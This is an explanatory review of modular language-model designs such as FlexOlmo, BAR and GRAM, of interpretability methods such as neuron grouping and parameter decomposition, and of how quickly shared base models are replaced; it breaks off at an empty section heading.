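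Merging the experts requires no further training. Each owner's row of the router matrix, r_i, starts as the average of numerical summaries of the owner's documents, and the owner then fine-tunes it. The developer stacks the rows to build the complete router. However, each private expert has competed only with the public expert, so its scores may be too high when several private experts compete. Shi and colleagues therefore add a negative number, b_i, to each private expert's score. For example, if the public expert scores 2.0 for a token and a private expert scores 2.3, a b_i of −0.5 lowers the private expert's score to 1.8, and the public expert ranks higher.

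They tested the method with a public expert and three others, for mathematics, code and educational text. The figures are averages over 24 tasks.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public model alone | 36.9 |
| Weighted average of separately trained models' weights | 42.2 |
| Weighted average of their predictions | 43.4 |
| FlexOlmo, experts trained without the frozen partner | 38.8 |
| FlexOlmo, no training after merging | 46.7 |
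| FlexOlmo, router tuned on public text | 47.8 |
| Ordinary MoE trained on all the data, same computation | 46.3 |
| Ordinary MoE trained on all the data, twice the computation | 51.5 |

FlexOlmo beat the other ways of combining separate models, as well as an ordinary MoE trained with the same amount of computation. An MoE trained with twice the computation, on as much data as all of FlexOlmo's experts together, scored 3.7 points higher than FlexOlmo, which is a fair estimate of how much keeping the data apart lowers the score. The full version of FlexOlmo has a public expert and seven others, with 37 billion weights, of which 20 billion are active for each token. It averaged 52.4 on a larger set of tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model.

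A data owner can withdraw by having the developer delete the expert trained on their data. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news, but its performance on unrelated tasks hardly changed. Deletion removes the data's influence completely because the data affected no other weights, which depends on the shared layers staying frozen.

An expert can leak some of its training data while it is in use. Shi and colleagues gave models the openings of 10,000 mathematics documents and checked whether they could reproduce the rest almost word for word. FlexOlmo with its mathematics expert did so for 0.7% of the documents, compared with 0.1% for a public model that had not been trained on them.

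The frozen layers also tie each expert to one version of the public model. Each expert has learned to process the outputs of those particular attention layers, so replacing the layers would probably mean retraining every expert. Shi and colleagues didn't try moving an old expert to a new base. When they applied the method to a stronger public model, trained on 4 trillion tokens, they trained new experts for mathematics and code. The large drop for experts trained without the frozen partner also suggests that experts must be trained to work together.

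### The Danish extension

FlexOlmo grows quickly as owners join. Adding seven experts took it from 7 billion weights to 37 billion, or about 4.3 billion per expert. This growth is a problem for Danish Foundation Models, a project to build open language models for Danish, whose partners include hospitals and public bodies with modest hardware. Ai2's July 2026 post *Modular LLMs at scale* describes how researchers at the University of Southern Denmark and the company Ordbogen shrank the design without Ai2's involvement.

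*FlexMoRE* (2026) keeps one full-size public expert and replaces most of the others with low-rank adapters, like those in LoRA. When the router chooses one of these adapters, the model runs the public expert with that adapter's correction applied. The adapters can have different ranks. According to Ai2, reasoning tasks need higher ranks than tasks that depend on recalling facts. The best configuration outperformed a version with full-size experts, with less than a third as many weights.

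The small experts are therefore easy to store and exchange, but they are less self-contained than FlexOlmo's full-size experts, which each have a complete MLP in every layer. An adapter holds only the difference from the public expert, so changing the public expert changes what the adapted expert computes, even if the attention layers stay the same.

### BAR: separate experts for post-training

FlexOlmo adds knowledge to a model during pretraining. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) tried to add skills and behaviour the same way in post-training, but found they couldn't keep the shared layers frozen throughout.

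Their method is called BAR, for Branch-Adapt-Route. They started with a 7-billion-parameter version of Ai2's Olmo 2 that had already gone through post-training, and added experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety. As in FlexOlmo, each new expert trains beside a frozen one that preserves the original model. Morrison and colleagues unfreeze more of the shared layers at each stage:

- During mid-training, which is further pretraining on text about the subject, all the shared layers stay frozen.
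- During SFT, the embedding and unembedding matrices can change, because the model may have to learn new tokens.
- During RL, every shared weight can change, including those in the attention layers.

The safety and tool-use experts went through SFT only. The mathematics and code experts went through all three stages.

Ai2's post about the work, *Train separately, merge together*, explains why the stricter recipe failed. With all the shared layers frozen, the reward didn't rise during RL. On tool use, an expert scored 20.3 with the embedding and unembedding matrices frozen and 46.4 with them trainable. Morrison and colleagues suspect that pretraining mostly adds knowledge, which fits into the MLPs, while post-training also has to change what the model attends to.

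After training, each of the four models has its own version of the shared layers. Morrison and colleagues average these versions, freeze everything except the router, and train the router on 5% of the SFT data. The table compares the result with retraining one model on all the new data. BTX is an earlier method that trains separate full models and then combines them into an MoE.

| Model | Overall | Mathematics | Code | Chat | Safety |
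|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.3 | 23.6 | 11.8 | 48.9 | 51.3 |
| BTX | 46.7 | 62.1 | 32.1 | 36.4 | 93.9 |
| BAR | 49.1 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 38.7 | 94.0 |
| Retraining, post-training only | 47.8 | 48.7 | 43.6 | 43.9 | 92.8 |
| Retraining, mid-training and post-training | 50.5 | 55.9 | 59.6 | 43.2 | 90.4 |

BAR performs nearly as well as full retraining overall, but the paper's claim that it doesn't degrade existing abilities is too strong. Its chat score was 10 points lower than the starting model's, about twice the drop with full retraining, even though the frozen expert was meant to preserve the starting model's abilities.

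Upgrading an expert takes less training than retraining the whole model, because only that expert and the router need to be trained. When the researchers replaced the code expert with one trained on better data and with RL, code performance rose by 16.5 points. Adding RL to the mathematics expert raised its score by 13 points. Ai2 reports that performance in the other subjects hardly changed in either case.

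These results give some evidence about whether experts need retraining when the shared layers change. Only the mathematics and code experts went through RL, so only they changed the attention weights. If the average covers all four models, the merged attention weights are

W + (Δ_math + Δ_code) / 4,

where W is the original and each Δ is the change made by one expert's training. The mathematics expert then runs with only a quarter of the attention changes it was trained with, plus a quarter of the code expert's. Yet its score was 55.8 before merging and 56.2 after, though the merged model can also draw on the other experts. Experts can evidently tolerate some change in the layers they share. They don't tolerate a great deal, at least without a router to keep them apart. When Morrison and colleagues trained ordinary models separately through mid-training and post-training and averaged all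 of their weights, the result scored 6.5 overall.

Because the attention weights are averaged, adding an expert that has gone through RL changes the weights that every other expert depends on. Explanations of those attention layers can then go out of date even if test scores for the other subjects stay the same. Deleting an expert doesn't fully undo its training unless the developer also recomputes the average without it.

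### Gradient routing: putting chosen knowledge where it can be removed

Some knowledge is useful to vetted researchers but dangerous for others to have. A developer could remove the relevant documents before training, but then the researchers would lose that knowledge too, and serving both groups would require two models. *Gradient routing*, which Alex Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, trains a single model and controls which weights learn from which documents. The developer can later delete the weights that hold the sensitive knowledge.

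Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserve a few attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer for the knowledge they may want to remove. When the model trains on a document labelled as sensitive, all of its weights are used for the prediction, but only the reserved ones change. When it trains on a document labelled as safe, the reserved weights are set to zero, so the rest of the model learns to predict without them. Unlabelled documents can change all the weights.

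Shilov and colleagues used this method to isolate biology in a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. The method slowed the learning of general knowledge by 6%. After deleting the reserved weights, they fine-tuned the model on biology to see how quickly the knowledge came back. The model needed 92 million tokens, as many as a model trained without any articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. A model that had learned biology normally and then gone through an established "unlearning" procedure needed only 13 million.

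Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module to the MLP in every layer for each restricted subject:

output = core(x) + Σ m_i module_i(x),

where m_i is 1 if module i is switched on and 0 if it is off. Four modules give 2⁴ = 16 combinations from one training run, while filtering the data would require a separate run for each.

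The main experiment used a model of 800 million parameters, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, and a rare programming language that stood in for specialised code. On virology text, the core and the virology module both run. The module always learns from the text, but the core learns from it only half the time. On general text, the software sometimes switches on a random module, so that the core learns to work with and without them. Because the core learns from some of the specialised text, the isolation is partial by design, whereas in FlexOlmo private data never changes a shared weight.

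Roland and colleagues measure the result with a *compute ratio*. The ratio is 0.6 if GRAM, with its virology module off, predicts virology text only as well as an ordinary model did after 6,000 of its 10,000 training steps. In a small test on children's stories, the ratio was 0.95 for topics whose modules were on, compared with 0.96 for models trained on filtered data. For one topic whose module was off, it was 0.61 with GRAM and 0.65 with filtering. General performance was slightly below an ordinary model's, at 0.94.

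The 800-million-parameter model gave similar results on real subjects and took the same computation to train as one ordinary run. Each module added 49 million weights, about 6% of the model. LoRA adapters trained on a filtered base worked about as well, but turning on all four together made performance worse in every category. GRAM's modules worked together even though they had never all been on during training.

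GRAM's advantage was largest when half of the training data had no labels. Filtering and LoRA have to treat unlabelled documents as general text, so the core learns from any virology among them. Their average ratio for subjects that should be missing was 0.85, compared with 0.60 for GRAM. This is probably because a module trained on labelled virology text is already active on similar text, so it learns much of the virology in the unlabelled documents. Shilov and colleagues found direct signs of this in their own models, where unlabelled sensitive text mostly changed the reserved weights. Roland and colleagues haven't yet confirmed it in GRAM.

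GRAM's results were close to those of data filtering in seven models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The ratio for removed subjects, which compares each model with an ordinary one of the same size, fell as the models grew. In absolute terms, however, the larger models still perform better on those subjects, as Roland and colleagues point out in a post about the work. The test of whether an attacker could restore the knowledge was limited to about half a million tokens of fine-tuning.

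According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, none of the company's production Claude models uses GRAM, and some dangerous knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. Roland and colleagues also don't know how post-training would affect the separation. This is a concern because RL in BAR worked only when the shared weights could change. If a developer post-trains a GRAM model with every module on and every weight trainable, some of the restricted knowledge could move into the core.

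### How independent the parts are

A part of a model can be independent in training, in use or in analysis. The designs differ mainly in training.

| Design | Can one part train while the rest stays fixed? | Can the part work without the rest? |
|---|---|---|
| EMO | Not in pretraining; a subset can train further afterwards | A group of experts can, with the shared layers |
| FlexOlmo | Yes | Only with the shared attention layers |
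| Danish extension | Yes | No, it also needs the public expert |
| BAR | In mid-training only; later stages change shared weights | Only with the shared layers |
| GRAM | No, the core and modules train together | No, but the core works without the modules |

None of the parts works without shared attention layers. Without them, a medical expert would process the word "cold" the same way whether the text was about an illness or the weather.

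Being able to analyze each part independently is further off. A quarter of EMO has about 3.5 billion weights, as many as some of the complete models whose circuits Li and Subramani found hard to separate. Knowing an expert's subject also tells us only when it runs. Two experts could both be active on medical text while one recalls drug names and the other tracks citations, and the routing wouldn't show which does which.

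Even a small module with a clear subject can be misleading when studied alone. Suppose the core of a GRAM model represents every virus as airborne by writing a 5 into the residual stream, and the virology module adds −4 for viruses that spread through blood. A researcher who studied only the module would find a rule about blood-borne viruses but wouldn't learn that the model treats all other viruses as airborne. Switching the module off would make the model wrong about blood-borne viruses, which would show that the module matters but wouldn't explain the rule it corrects.

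These designs still make some of an interpreter's work easier. Wang and colleagues suggest monitoring which experts a model uses. If a mathematics question strongly activates experts for creative writing, a developer could investigate without understanding how the mathematics or creative writing experts work. Removing every private expert from FlexOlmo restores the public model exactly, so an explanation of the public model applies in full. With a private expert switched on, researchers would have to retest the feature labels in later layers, even though the attention weights there are frozen.

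The teams judged their experts mainly by test scores, prediction errors and routing, so it is unknown whether the features and circuits inside an expert are simpler than those in an ordinary MLP. The training did not reward simplicity. A developer who wants parts that people can understand has to train for that directly, for instance by forcing most of the weights to be zero.

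## Finding parts of a model that can be read one at a time

EMO's experts specialise because a training rule pushes them to. Most existing base models were trained without such a rule, so researchers have to look for the parts that ordinary training produced. Some researchers group a model's neurons by the text that activates them. This works on models with billions of parameters but reveals little about what a group computes. Others use parameter decomposition, which divides the weights into simple pieces that don't have to line up with neurons or attention heads. This gives a more detailed account, but the largest complete language model that the method's developers report decomposing has only 67 million parameters.

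### Grouping neurons by the text that activates them

Xiao and colleagues looked for their "emergent bricks" among the MLP neurons of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. They chose seven functions: coding, mathematics, linguistic analysis, general knowledge, translation, ethics and writing. They took 1,000 examples of each function, none of which needed any of the other six, from a public set of instructions labelled with the abilities they require. They then measured each neuron's average activity on each example.

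A neuron's score for coding measures how well its activity picks out coding prompts. All the prompts are ranked from strongest to weakest activation. For each coding prompt, we take the share of prompts that are about coding, counting from the top of the ranking up to and including that prompt. The score is the average of these shares. If two of four prompts are about coding and they rank first and third, the shares are 1/1 and 2/3, and the score is 0.83. A perfect detector would score 1, and with seven equally common functions, a neuron that responded at random would score about 0.14.

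In most layers, the best neurons for coding, mathematics and translation scored above 0.8. Scores dropped quickly after the best few, and the average neuron did no better than chance. Xiao and colleagues point out that these three functions involve text that looks very different from ordinary English, which probably makes their neurons easier to find. A neuron could therefore score high for translation by responding to French words, without doing any translating.

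Removing neurons is a better test of what they do. Xiao and colleagues switched off the 5% of neurons with the highest scores for one function and measured how much worse the model predicted text of all seven kinds. The damage was usually greatest for the function whose neurons they had removed. But removing the knowledge neurons in Llama or the translation neurons in Mistral harmed every function, possibly because those sets included neurons that are active on almost any input. Switching off the 70% of neurons with the weakest activations at each token hardly affected predictions, which supports the premise that a model uses only a small share of its parts at a time.

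These groups depend on categories that the researchers picked beforehand. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, used an algorithm that finds the groups and the categories together. They ran three instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, on a collection of prompts and put the activations in a table with a row for each neuron and a column for each prompt. The algorithm, IterD, assigns every neuron and every prompt to exactly one of K modules so as to maximise

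L = ξ × B.

Here ξ is the average activation in the cells where the neuron and the prompt belong to the same module, after rescaling to make neurons comparable. B is the harmonic mean of the modules' sizes, where a module's size is its number of neurons times its number of prompts. B prevents the algorithm from making one huge module and several tiny ones. With 100 neurons, 100 prompts and two modules, B is 2,500 for an even split into two 50 × 50 modules, but only about 2 for a split into 99 × 99 and 1 × 1.

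IterD starts from a simple clustering. It moves each neuron in turn to the module that gives the highest L, does the same for each prompt, and repeats both steps until no neuron or prompt changes module.

With K, the number of modules, set to 10, the modules in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct included one for algorithmic programming and one for writing. With K set to 20, programming split into narrower modules, such as code analysis and debugging, and writing split into creative, formal and professional writing. Yu and colleagues see this as a hierarchy of functions inside the model. However, most clustering methods produce narrower groups when set to produce more of them. The module names also came from a language model's summaries of the prompts that activated each module.

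To test the modules, Yu and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict a prompt's category from the average activation of each module. For the 3-billion-parameter model with 15 modules, the classifier was right 81.7% of the time, compared with 77.5% for the best of five standard clustering methods. The modules therefore contain information about the type of prompt, but the cruder groupings from standard methods contain most of it too.

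This doesn't establish that the modules have separate functions, because the main experiments measure activity and don't switch any modules off. Two neurons that are active on the same prompts can have opposite effects, one raising a word's score and the other lowering it, and IterD would put both in the same module. IterD also has to assign each neuron to a single module. Yu and colleagues use this rule as a simplification to capture each neuron's main function, and accept that a neuron may also contribute to other functions.

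### A weight matrix as a sum of simple parts

Parameter decomposition starts from the weights, as Bushnaq proposed when discussing his imagined animal features. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, called *subcomponents*. Each subcomponent measures how far the input extends along one direction and adds a proportional amount of another direction to the output. A rank-one LoRA update has the same form.

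For example, the 2 × 2 matrix W below is the sum of parts A and B.

| Matrix | First row | Second row | Direction it reads | Direction it writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 3, 1 | 1, 3 | | |
| Part A | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | (1, 1) | (2, 2) |
| Part B | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |

For the input (1, 1), W gives (4, 4). Part A also gives (4, 4) and part B gives (0, 0), so a researcher could delete part B without changing the result for this input. For the input (1, −1), part B gives the whole answer, (2, −2), and part A gives (0, 0). For the input (1, 0), both parts contribute, and their sum is (2, 2) + (1, −1) = (3, 1).

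W can also be split into other pairs of rank-one matrices, such as one with rows (3, 1) and (0, 0) and one with rows (0, 0) and (1, 3). But with this split, the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) each need both matrices. If the model only receives those two inputs, A and B are the better description because each input needs only one of them. Parameter decomposition searches for splits like A and B across all the text a model processes.

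The parts it finds don't add up exactly to the original matrix, so the method keeps a remainder,

Δ = W − Σ U_c V_cᵀ,

where V_c is the direction that subcomponent c reads and U_c is the direction it writes. If training had found part B at only 90% of its strength, the remainder would have rows (0.1, −0.1) and (−0.1, 0.1). There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, since a model can represent more concepts than it has dimensions.

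### Learning which parts matter

The earliest method of this kind was attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) describes why it was impractical. Each APD component is as large as the whole model, so 1,000 components take up 1,000 times as much memory as the model. Researchers have to decide in advance how many components each input may use, and APD found the right parts only for a narrow range of settings. It also estimates a component's importance from gradients, which can be a poor guide to the effect of removing that component.

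Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) replaces these large components with rank-one subcomponents of single matrices. For a matrix with 768 rows and 3,072 columns, a subcomponent takes 768 + 3,072 = 3,840 numbers instead of 2.36 million. SPD also estimates importance by weakening the parts and checking the result. For each input, a trained function gives every subcomponent an importance score g between 0 and 1. The software then draws a random number r between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent and multiplies the subcomponent by

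m = g + (1 − g) r.

A subcomponent with g = 1 always keeps its full strength, while one with g = 0 can have any m from 0 to 1. With g = 0.2 and r = 0.5, m is 0.6. The model runs with these weakened weights, and training penalises any difference from its original output. Another penalty pushes the importance scores down, so a subcomponent should keep a high score only if weakening it would change the output.

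Weakening the parts by different amounts catches errors that removing them all at once would miss. Suppose one part adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, so they would look unimportant in a test that always removes both, even though removing either one alone shifts the output by 5.

Allowing the other components to be partly on also rules out a decomposition that merely memorises the training data. Such a decomposition could have a separate component for every text, which reproduces the model's output on that text perfectly when all the others are switched off. These components would form a lookup table that had nothing to do with how the model works. If the other components can be partly on, they interfere with one another and spoil the output.

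SPD recovered the known mechanisms of several toy models, including some that APD could not handle. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) then extended the approach to a complete language model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. Most of the main contributors work at Goodfire, an interpretability company.

Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), still weakens low-scoring subcomponents at random, but it also uses gradient ascent to search for the values of r that do the most damage, because random values are unlikely to produce a harmful combination among thousands of subcomponents. Training then adjusts the subcomponents and their scores so that these values do less damage.

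VPD also penalizes subcomponents that matter on many tokens. The researchers had noticed that a single subcomponent could do two unrelated jobs, one when the input pointed along the direction it reads and the other when the input pointed against it. The penalty for a subcomponent that is fully important on n tokens is proportional to n log₂(1 + n), so splitting two jobs between two subcomponents lowers the total. For example, if each job involves seven tokens, one subcomponent that does both adds 14 log₂ 15, or about 55, while two separate subcomponents add 2 × 7 log₂ 8 = 42.

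### A small language model in 10,000 parts

Bushnaq's team trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million weights on part of the Pile, a large collection of text. They decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices, which hold about 28 million weights, into subcomponents, and left out the embedding and unembedding matrices. The method allowed up to 38,912 subcomponents but used only about 10,000. On average, 205 of these, or about 2%, were important at any one token.

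The table gives the model's prediction loss when it runs on subcomponents without the remainder. The last column gives the share of its original training that the model had completed when it reached the same loss.

| Subcomponents running | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| All, with unimportant ones weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
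| Only those with a score above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with a score above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The loss rises only a little, but models improve slowly late in training, so even a small rise is equivalent to losing much of the training. The SAE that Gao and colleagues fitted to one layer of GPT-4 reached 10% by this measure, and VPD gets similar or better figures with every layer decomposed. This comparison is rough because GPT-4 is much larger and the measure depends on how efficiently each model was trained.

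Under stronger adversarial searches, weakening some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents can change the model's output drastically. After 20 steps of searching for the most damaging way to weaken them, the KL divergence from the original model's output was 0.83. It rose to 3.8 after 80 steps and 40 after 320.

Bushnaq and colleagues want to make the decomposition more robust but argue against aiming for complete robustness. Each inactive part adds a little noise, and an adversary can make the noise from many of them add up until it changes the answer. A decomposition that had to withstand this might need to count nearly every part as important on every input. They have no firm rule for how much robustness is enough, but suggest considering which parts a researcher might realistically want to remove. Anyone who hoped to reuse the labels after fine-tuning would likewise have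 to consider which combinations of parts fine-tuning might realistically strengthen or weaken.

The team also compared VPD with *transcoders*, sparse dictionaries that imitate the output of an MLP. When each method used its standard training objective, VPD's predictions degraded less for a given number of active parts. That clear advantage disappeared when both methods used the same objectives, although VPD performed better when the test differed from the training.

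The web version of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) tests how coherent VPD's subcomponents are. A language model is given several texts on which a subcomponent is important and one on which it isn't, and has to pick the odd one out. This was about as easy for VPD's subcomponents as for ordinary transcoder features, but only after importance scores below 0.1 were ignored.

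When VPD was run with between half and four times the original number of available subcomponents, the number in use stayed about the same, whereas larger transcoders divided broad features into narrower ones. This is encouraging for reuse, because a label is more useful if it doesn't depend on the chosen dictionary size.

### Attention parts that span several heads

Researchers usually study attention one head at a time, but training doesn't force each head to do a complete job. A VPD subcomponent can represent a job that several heads share, because it covers a whole attention matrix, which contains the weights of all the heads in that layer.

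Attention depends on a query from the current token, with vector x, and a key from an earlier token, with vector y. Leaving out the adjustment for their distance apart, the strength with which x draws on y in head h is

Σ (V_Q,c · x) (U_Q,c^h · U_K,k^h) (V_K,k · y),

summed over every pair of a query subcomponent c and a key subcomponent k. The outer terms measure how strongly the two tokens activate the two subcomponents. The middle term gives how well the subcomponents work together in that head. If the outer terms are 2 and 3 and the middle term is 0.5 in one head and 0.2 in another, the same pair adds 3 to the attention score in one head and 1.2 in the other.

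In the model's second attention layer, one query subcomponent is active on forms of "to be" and similar verbs. Together with a key subcomponent that is active on "it", it detects phrases such as "it is". Another key subcomponent responds to words like "there" that often come before such verbs. Braun and colleagues found that most query and key subcomponents in this layer had substantial weights in all six heads. They treat this as only weak evidence that computations are spread across heads, so they also examined three attention behaviours in detail, including attention to the previous token. If larger models work this way, a circuit built out of whole heads would split some mechanisms and combine others.

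### Six parts or 150

After "The princess lost", the model gives the word "her" a probability of 0.586. The team kept only the 150 subcomponents needed for this prediction and checked the rest by weakening them randomly and adversarially.

The strongest influences came by two routes. One carries the information that the princess is female from "princess" to "lost" through the last attention layer. Removing a single subcomponent on this route from the full model changed the model's top prediction to "his". The other route starts from the verb "lost" and makes a pronoun more likely.

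When the team switched off everything outside the circuit, without adversarial checks, they found a circuit of only six subcomponents, which lie on almost exactly these two routes. The six alone gave "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the full model did, and also produced "her" after "The lady lost". But when the team adversarially weakened the other parts, the probability fell below 0.0005 with the circuit of six, and only to 0.443 with the circuit of 150.

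The six subcomponents can produce the answer, but they don't suppress other parts of the model that would produce different ones. Braun and colleagues think the same problem affects much of the research that identifies circuits by switching off everything else. Prakash and colleagues used this general kind of test when they ran 72 heads of Llama-7B alone and found that the circuit still worked in the fine-tuned versions. Their result shows that the circuit survived fine-tuning, but not whether the parts that suppress competing answers did too.

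Even the circuit of 150 subcomponents is an incomplete explanation. The team's graphs show how strongly each subcomponent influences another on one prompt, but they don't contain enough information to compute the model's answer. That would also require a description of how the subcomponents combine inside the MLPs' nonlinear functions, which Bushnaq and colleagues have only begun to study.

### Editing one part by hand

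If a subcomponent's label is right, changing the subcomponent should have a predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on emoticons such as ":)". They found six subcomponents in one MLP matrix that were active on the first character of an emoticon and hardly active elsewhere, even when the same character was used for something else. In one of the six, they replaced the output direction with a direction that raises the score of the letter "o". The edited model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, ":o".

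The team compared this edit with LoRA adapters trained to do the same thing while changing as little else as possible. An adapter trained on 10 examples disturbed the nearby text less than the manual edit did but disturbed text elsewhere more. With 947 examples, the adapter did better than the manual edit on both measures. The manual edit required no training examples, but the model had to be decomposed first. The team also used the decomposition for LoRA, since they found the adapters' training examples with the chosen subcomponent.

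Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the emoticon task because the model had a few subcomponents dedicated to it. The experiment therefore shows that a label can be accurate enough to guide an edit, but not how often this would work.

### Describing fine-tuning as a change to parts

The most useful application for comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version would be to describe the change in terms of subcomponents that already have labels. Bushnaq and colleagues propose this as future work, where each training step could be described as strengthening, weakening or modifying existing subcomponents, or as adding new ones. They also suggest applying VPD to the difference between the two sets of weights.

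For the 2 × 2 matrix, such a description could be more informative than a count of changed weights. Suppose fine-tuning changes the rows of W from (3, 1) and (1, 3) to (4, 2) and (2, 4). All four weights change, but the difference is exactly half of part A, so fine-tuning has made that part 50% stronger. A researcher who had already explained part A would have little left to explain.

Now suppose fine-tuning adds a matrix with rows (1, −1) and (1, −1). This matrix reads the same direction as part B but writes along (1, 1), as part A does. It connects two directions that were already labeled, so the old labels would help, but someone would still have to work out what the new connection does.

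We don't know how often real changes would be as simple as the increase in part A. The 10,000 or so subcomponents in use can cover at most 10,000 of the 28 million dimensions in which the decomposed weights can change, or about 0.04%. A random change would lie almost entirely outside those dimensions. But fine-tuning isn't random, and if it mostly adjusts mechanisms the base already has, far more of the change should fall within them. Measuring that share in a small model would directly test whether researchers can interpret a base once and then review only the changes.

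The amount of compute required is another obstacle. In VPD, a single large network computes the importance scores for all the subcomponents. Based on the dimensions that Bushnaq and colleagues list, this network has roughly 540 million weights, about eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. The model doesn't need the network once the analysis is finished, but a similar ratio would be a serious problem for a base with 70 billion weights. The team hopes to improve both the network and the adversarial search. They also suggest decomposing a model only for a chosen subset of its data, which could take much less compute and might suit the review of a narrow adaptation.

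Grouping subcomponents into mechanisms is also an unfinished problem. One mechanism may need several subcomponents in different matrices, but the team's clustering method combines only those that matter at the same token position, so it can miss a mechanism whose query and key act at different positions. A more basic problem is that there is no agreed measure of how simple a part is. Bushnaq and colleagues rely on low rank and infrequent use as proxies, but don't claim these are the best ones.

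### Training with mostly zero weights

Developers could make this work easier by training a model with simpler weights from the start. In November 2025, OpenAI researchers described transformers trained with most of their weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. A neuron is much easier to trace by hand when only four of its 4,096 possible inputs have nonzero weights than when all of them do. However, a sparser model is less capable than a denser one of the same size.

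Even when a model has few connections, each one may not have a simple meaning. A July 2026 analysis of one such sparse model found that between 12 and 31% of its weights had a single short description. That would be a remarkable share for an ordinary model, where hardly anyone tries to explain individual weights, but it leaves more than two thirds without one. Training sparse models also doesn't help explain a base already trained in the usual way, unless researchers can build a sparse model that faithfully imitates it.

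### Whether a part belongs to one task

A label is most useful for reviewing fine-tuned versions if the labeled part matters consistently and only for a limited range of tasks. Li and Subramani found that circuits of whole heads and MLP blocks were consistent but barely specific to their tasks. Circuits of neurons were task-specific, but they hardly recurred from one example to the next.

The neuron groups that Xiao and colleagues found seem to have both properties, but partly because of how the neurons were chosen. They scored each neuron by how well its activity on a prompt indicated the prompt's function, so a neuron could be included even if no particular answer depended on it. For instance, a neuron might be active on most mathematics prompts because it responds to equals signs, while each sum depends on a different set of other neurons. Switching off the group would still make the model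 worse at mathematics overall. A researcher could use the group to decide which neurons to watch during fine-tuning on mathematics, but not to explain how the model adds two numbers.

VPD's subcomponents may offer a better compromise. The team repeated the pronoun experiment with "The prince lost his crown" and found a circuit of 160 subcomponents. Of the 150 in the princess circuit, 95 reappeared at the same positions, including the route from "lost" to a pronoun. The route carrying the information that the princess is female was missing, as it should be for a prince. The subcomponents were far more consistent between sentences than Li and Subramani's neurons. However, the two sentences are almost identical, and some of the shared subcomponents probably serve general functions, such as attending to the previous token.

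There is some evidence that individual subcomponents are specific too. When the model has to close the angle bracket in "< u, v", it gives ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing two MLP subcomponents lowered this to 0.046 and shifted probability to other closing marks, such as ")". The two subcomponents evidently help the model choose the right bracket, while other parts track that something is open. To apply Li and Subramani's test, researchers would remove the bracket subcomponents while the model predicts pronouns, and the pronoun subcomponents while it closes brackets, then compare the damage over many examples of each task.

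## How often shared bases are replaced, and what carries over

An explanation of a base model describes one set of weights. If the developer replaces the base soon after researchers explain it, there may be few fine-tuned versions left on which to reuse the work. How quickly bases change depends on what one counts. Leading companies release models every few weeks, but several releases can come from one pretrained base, and openly published weights stay the same as long as anyone keeps a copy.

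### Turnover among the leading models

The research institute Epoch AI combines scores from over 50 benchmarks into an index and records which model is at the top. GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024 and was the first of 17 models to lead through June 2026. These models held the lead for a median of about seven weeks. At that rate, about seven new models would take the lead while researchers spent a year studying the best one. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at the top in September 2026, which brings the count to at least 18.

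This is a poor measure of how quickly bases change. Epoch counts any rise in the estimated score as a change of leader. GPT-5 led for 61 days, until the release of GPT-5 Pro, a model from the same family. GPT-5 Pro scored 150.5, with an uncertainty range of 147 to 157, while GPT-5 scored 150.0. A company that has built a product on one model can also keep using that model when a competitor releases a better one.

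Retirement dates are more useful. The table covers models that OpenAI sells through its API, which lets other companies' software use them. Its dates come from endoflife.date, a website that tracks when software goes out of support.

| Model | Released | Shutdown in the API | Months available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | October 2026 | 43 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | January 2027 | 32 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | January 2027 | 21 |
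| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 | 16 |
| GPT-5.3 Chat | March 2026 | August 2026 | 5 |

Model lifetimes seem to be getting much shorter, but the table exaggerates the trend because it includes a recent model only if OpenAI retired it early. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, still had no shutdown date in late November 2026.

OpenAI tends to remove models from ChatGPT sooner than from the API. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 (Quartz, 2026), eleven months before the model's API shutdown date. When GPT-5.5 Instant became the default in May 2026, paying users could keep GPT-5.3 for three more months. The Decoder reports a notice period of 90 days for o3 and 30 days for GPT-4.5. However, a new generation doesn't always replace the old one immediately. According to OpenAI, releasing GPT-6 in ChatGPT didn't itself retire the older models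 that users could select.

### New releases and new bases

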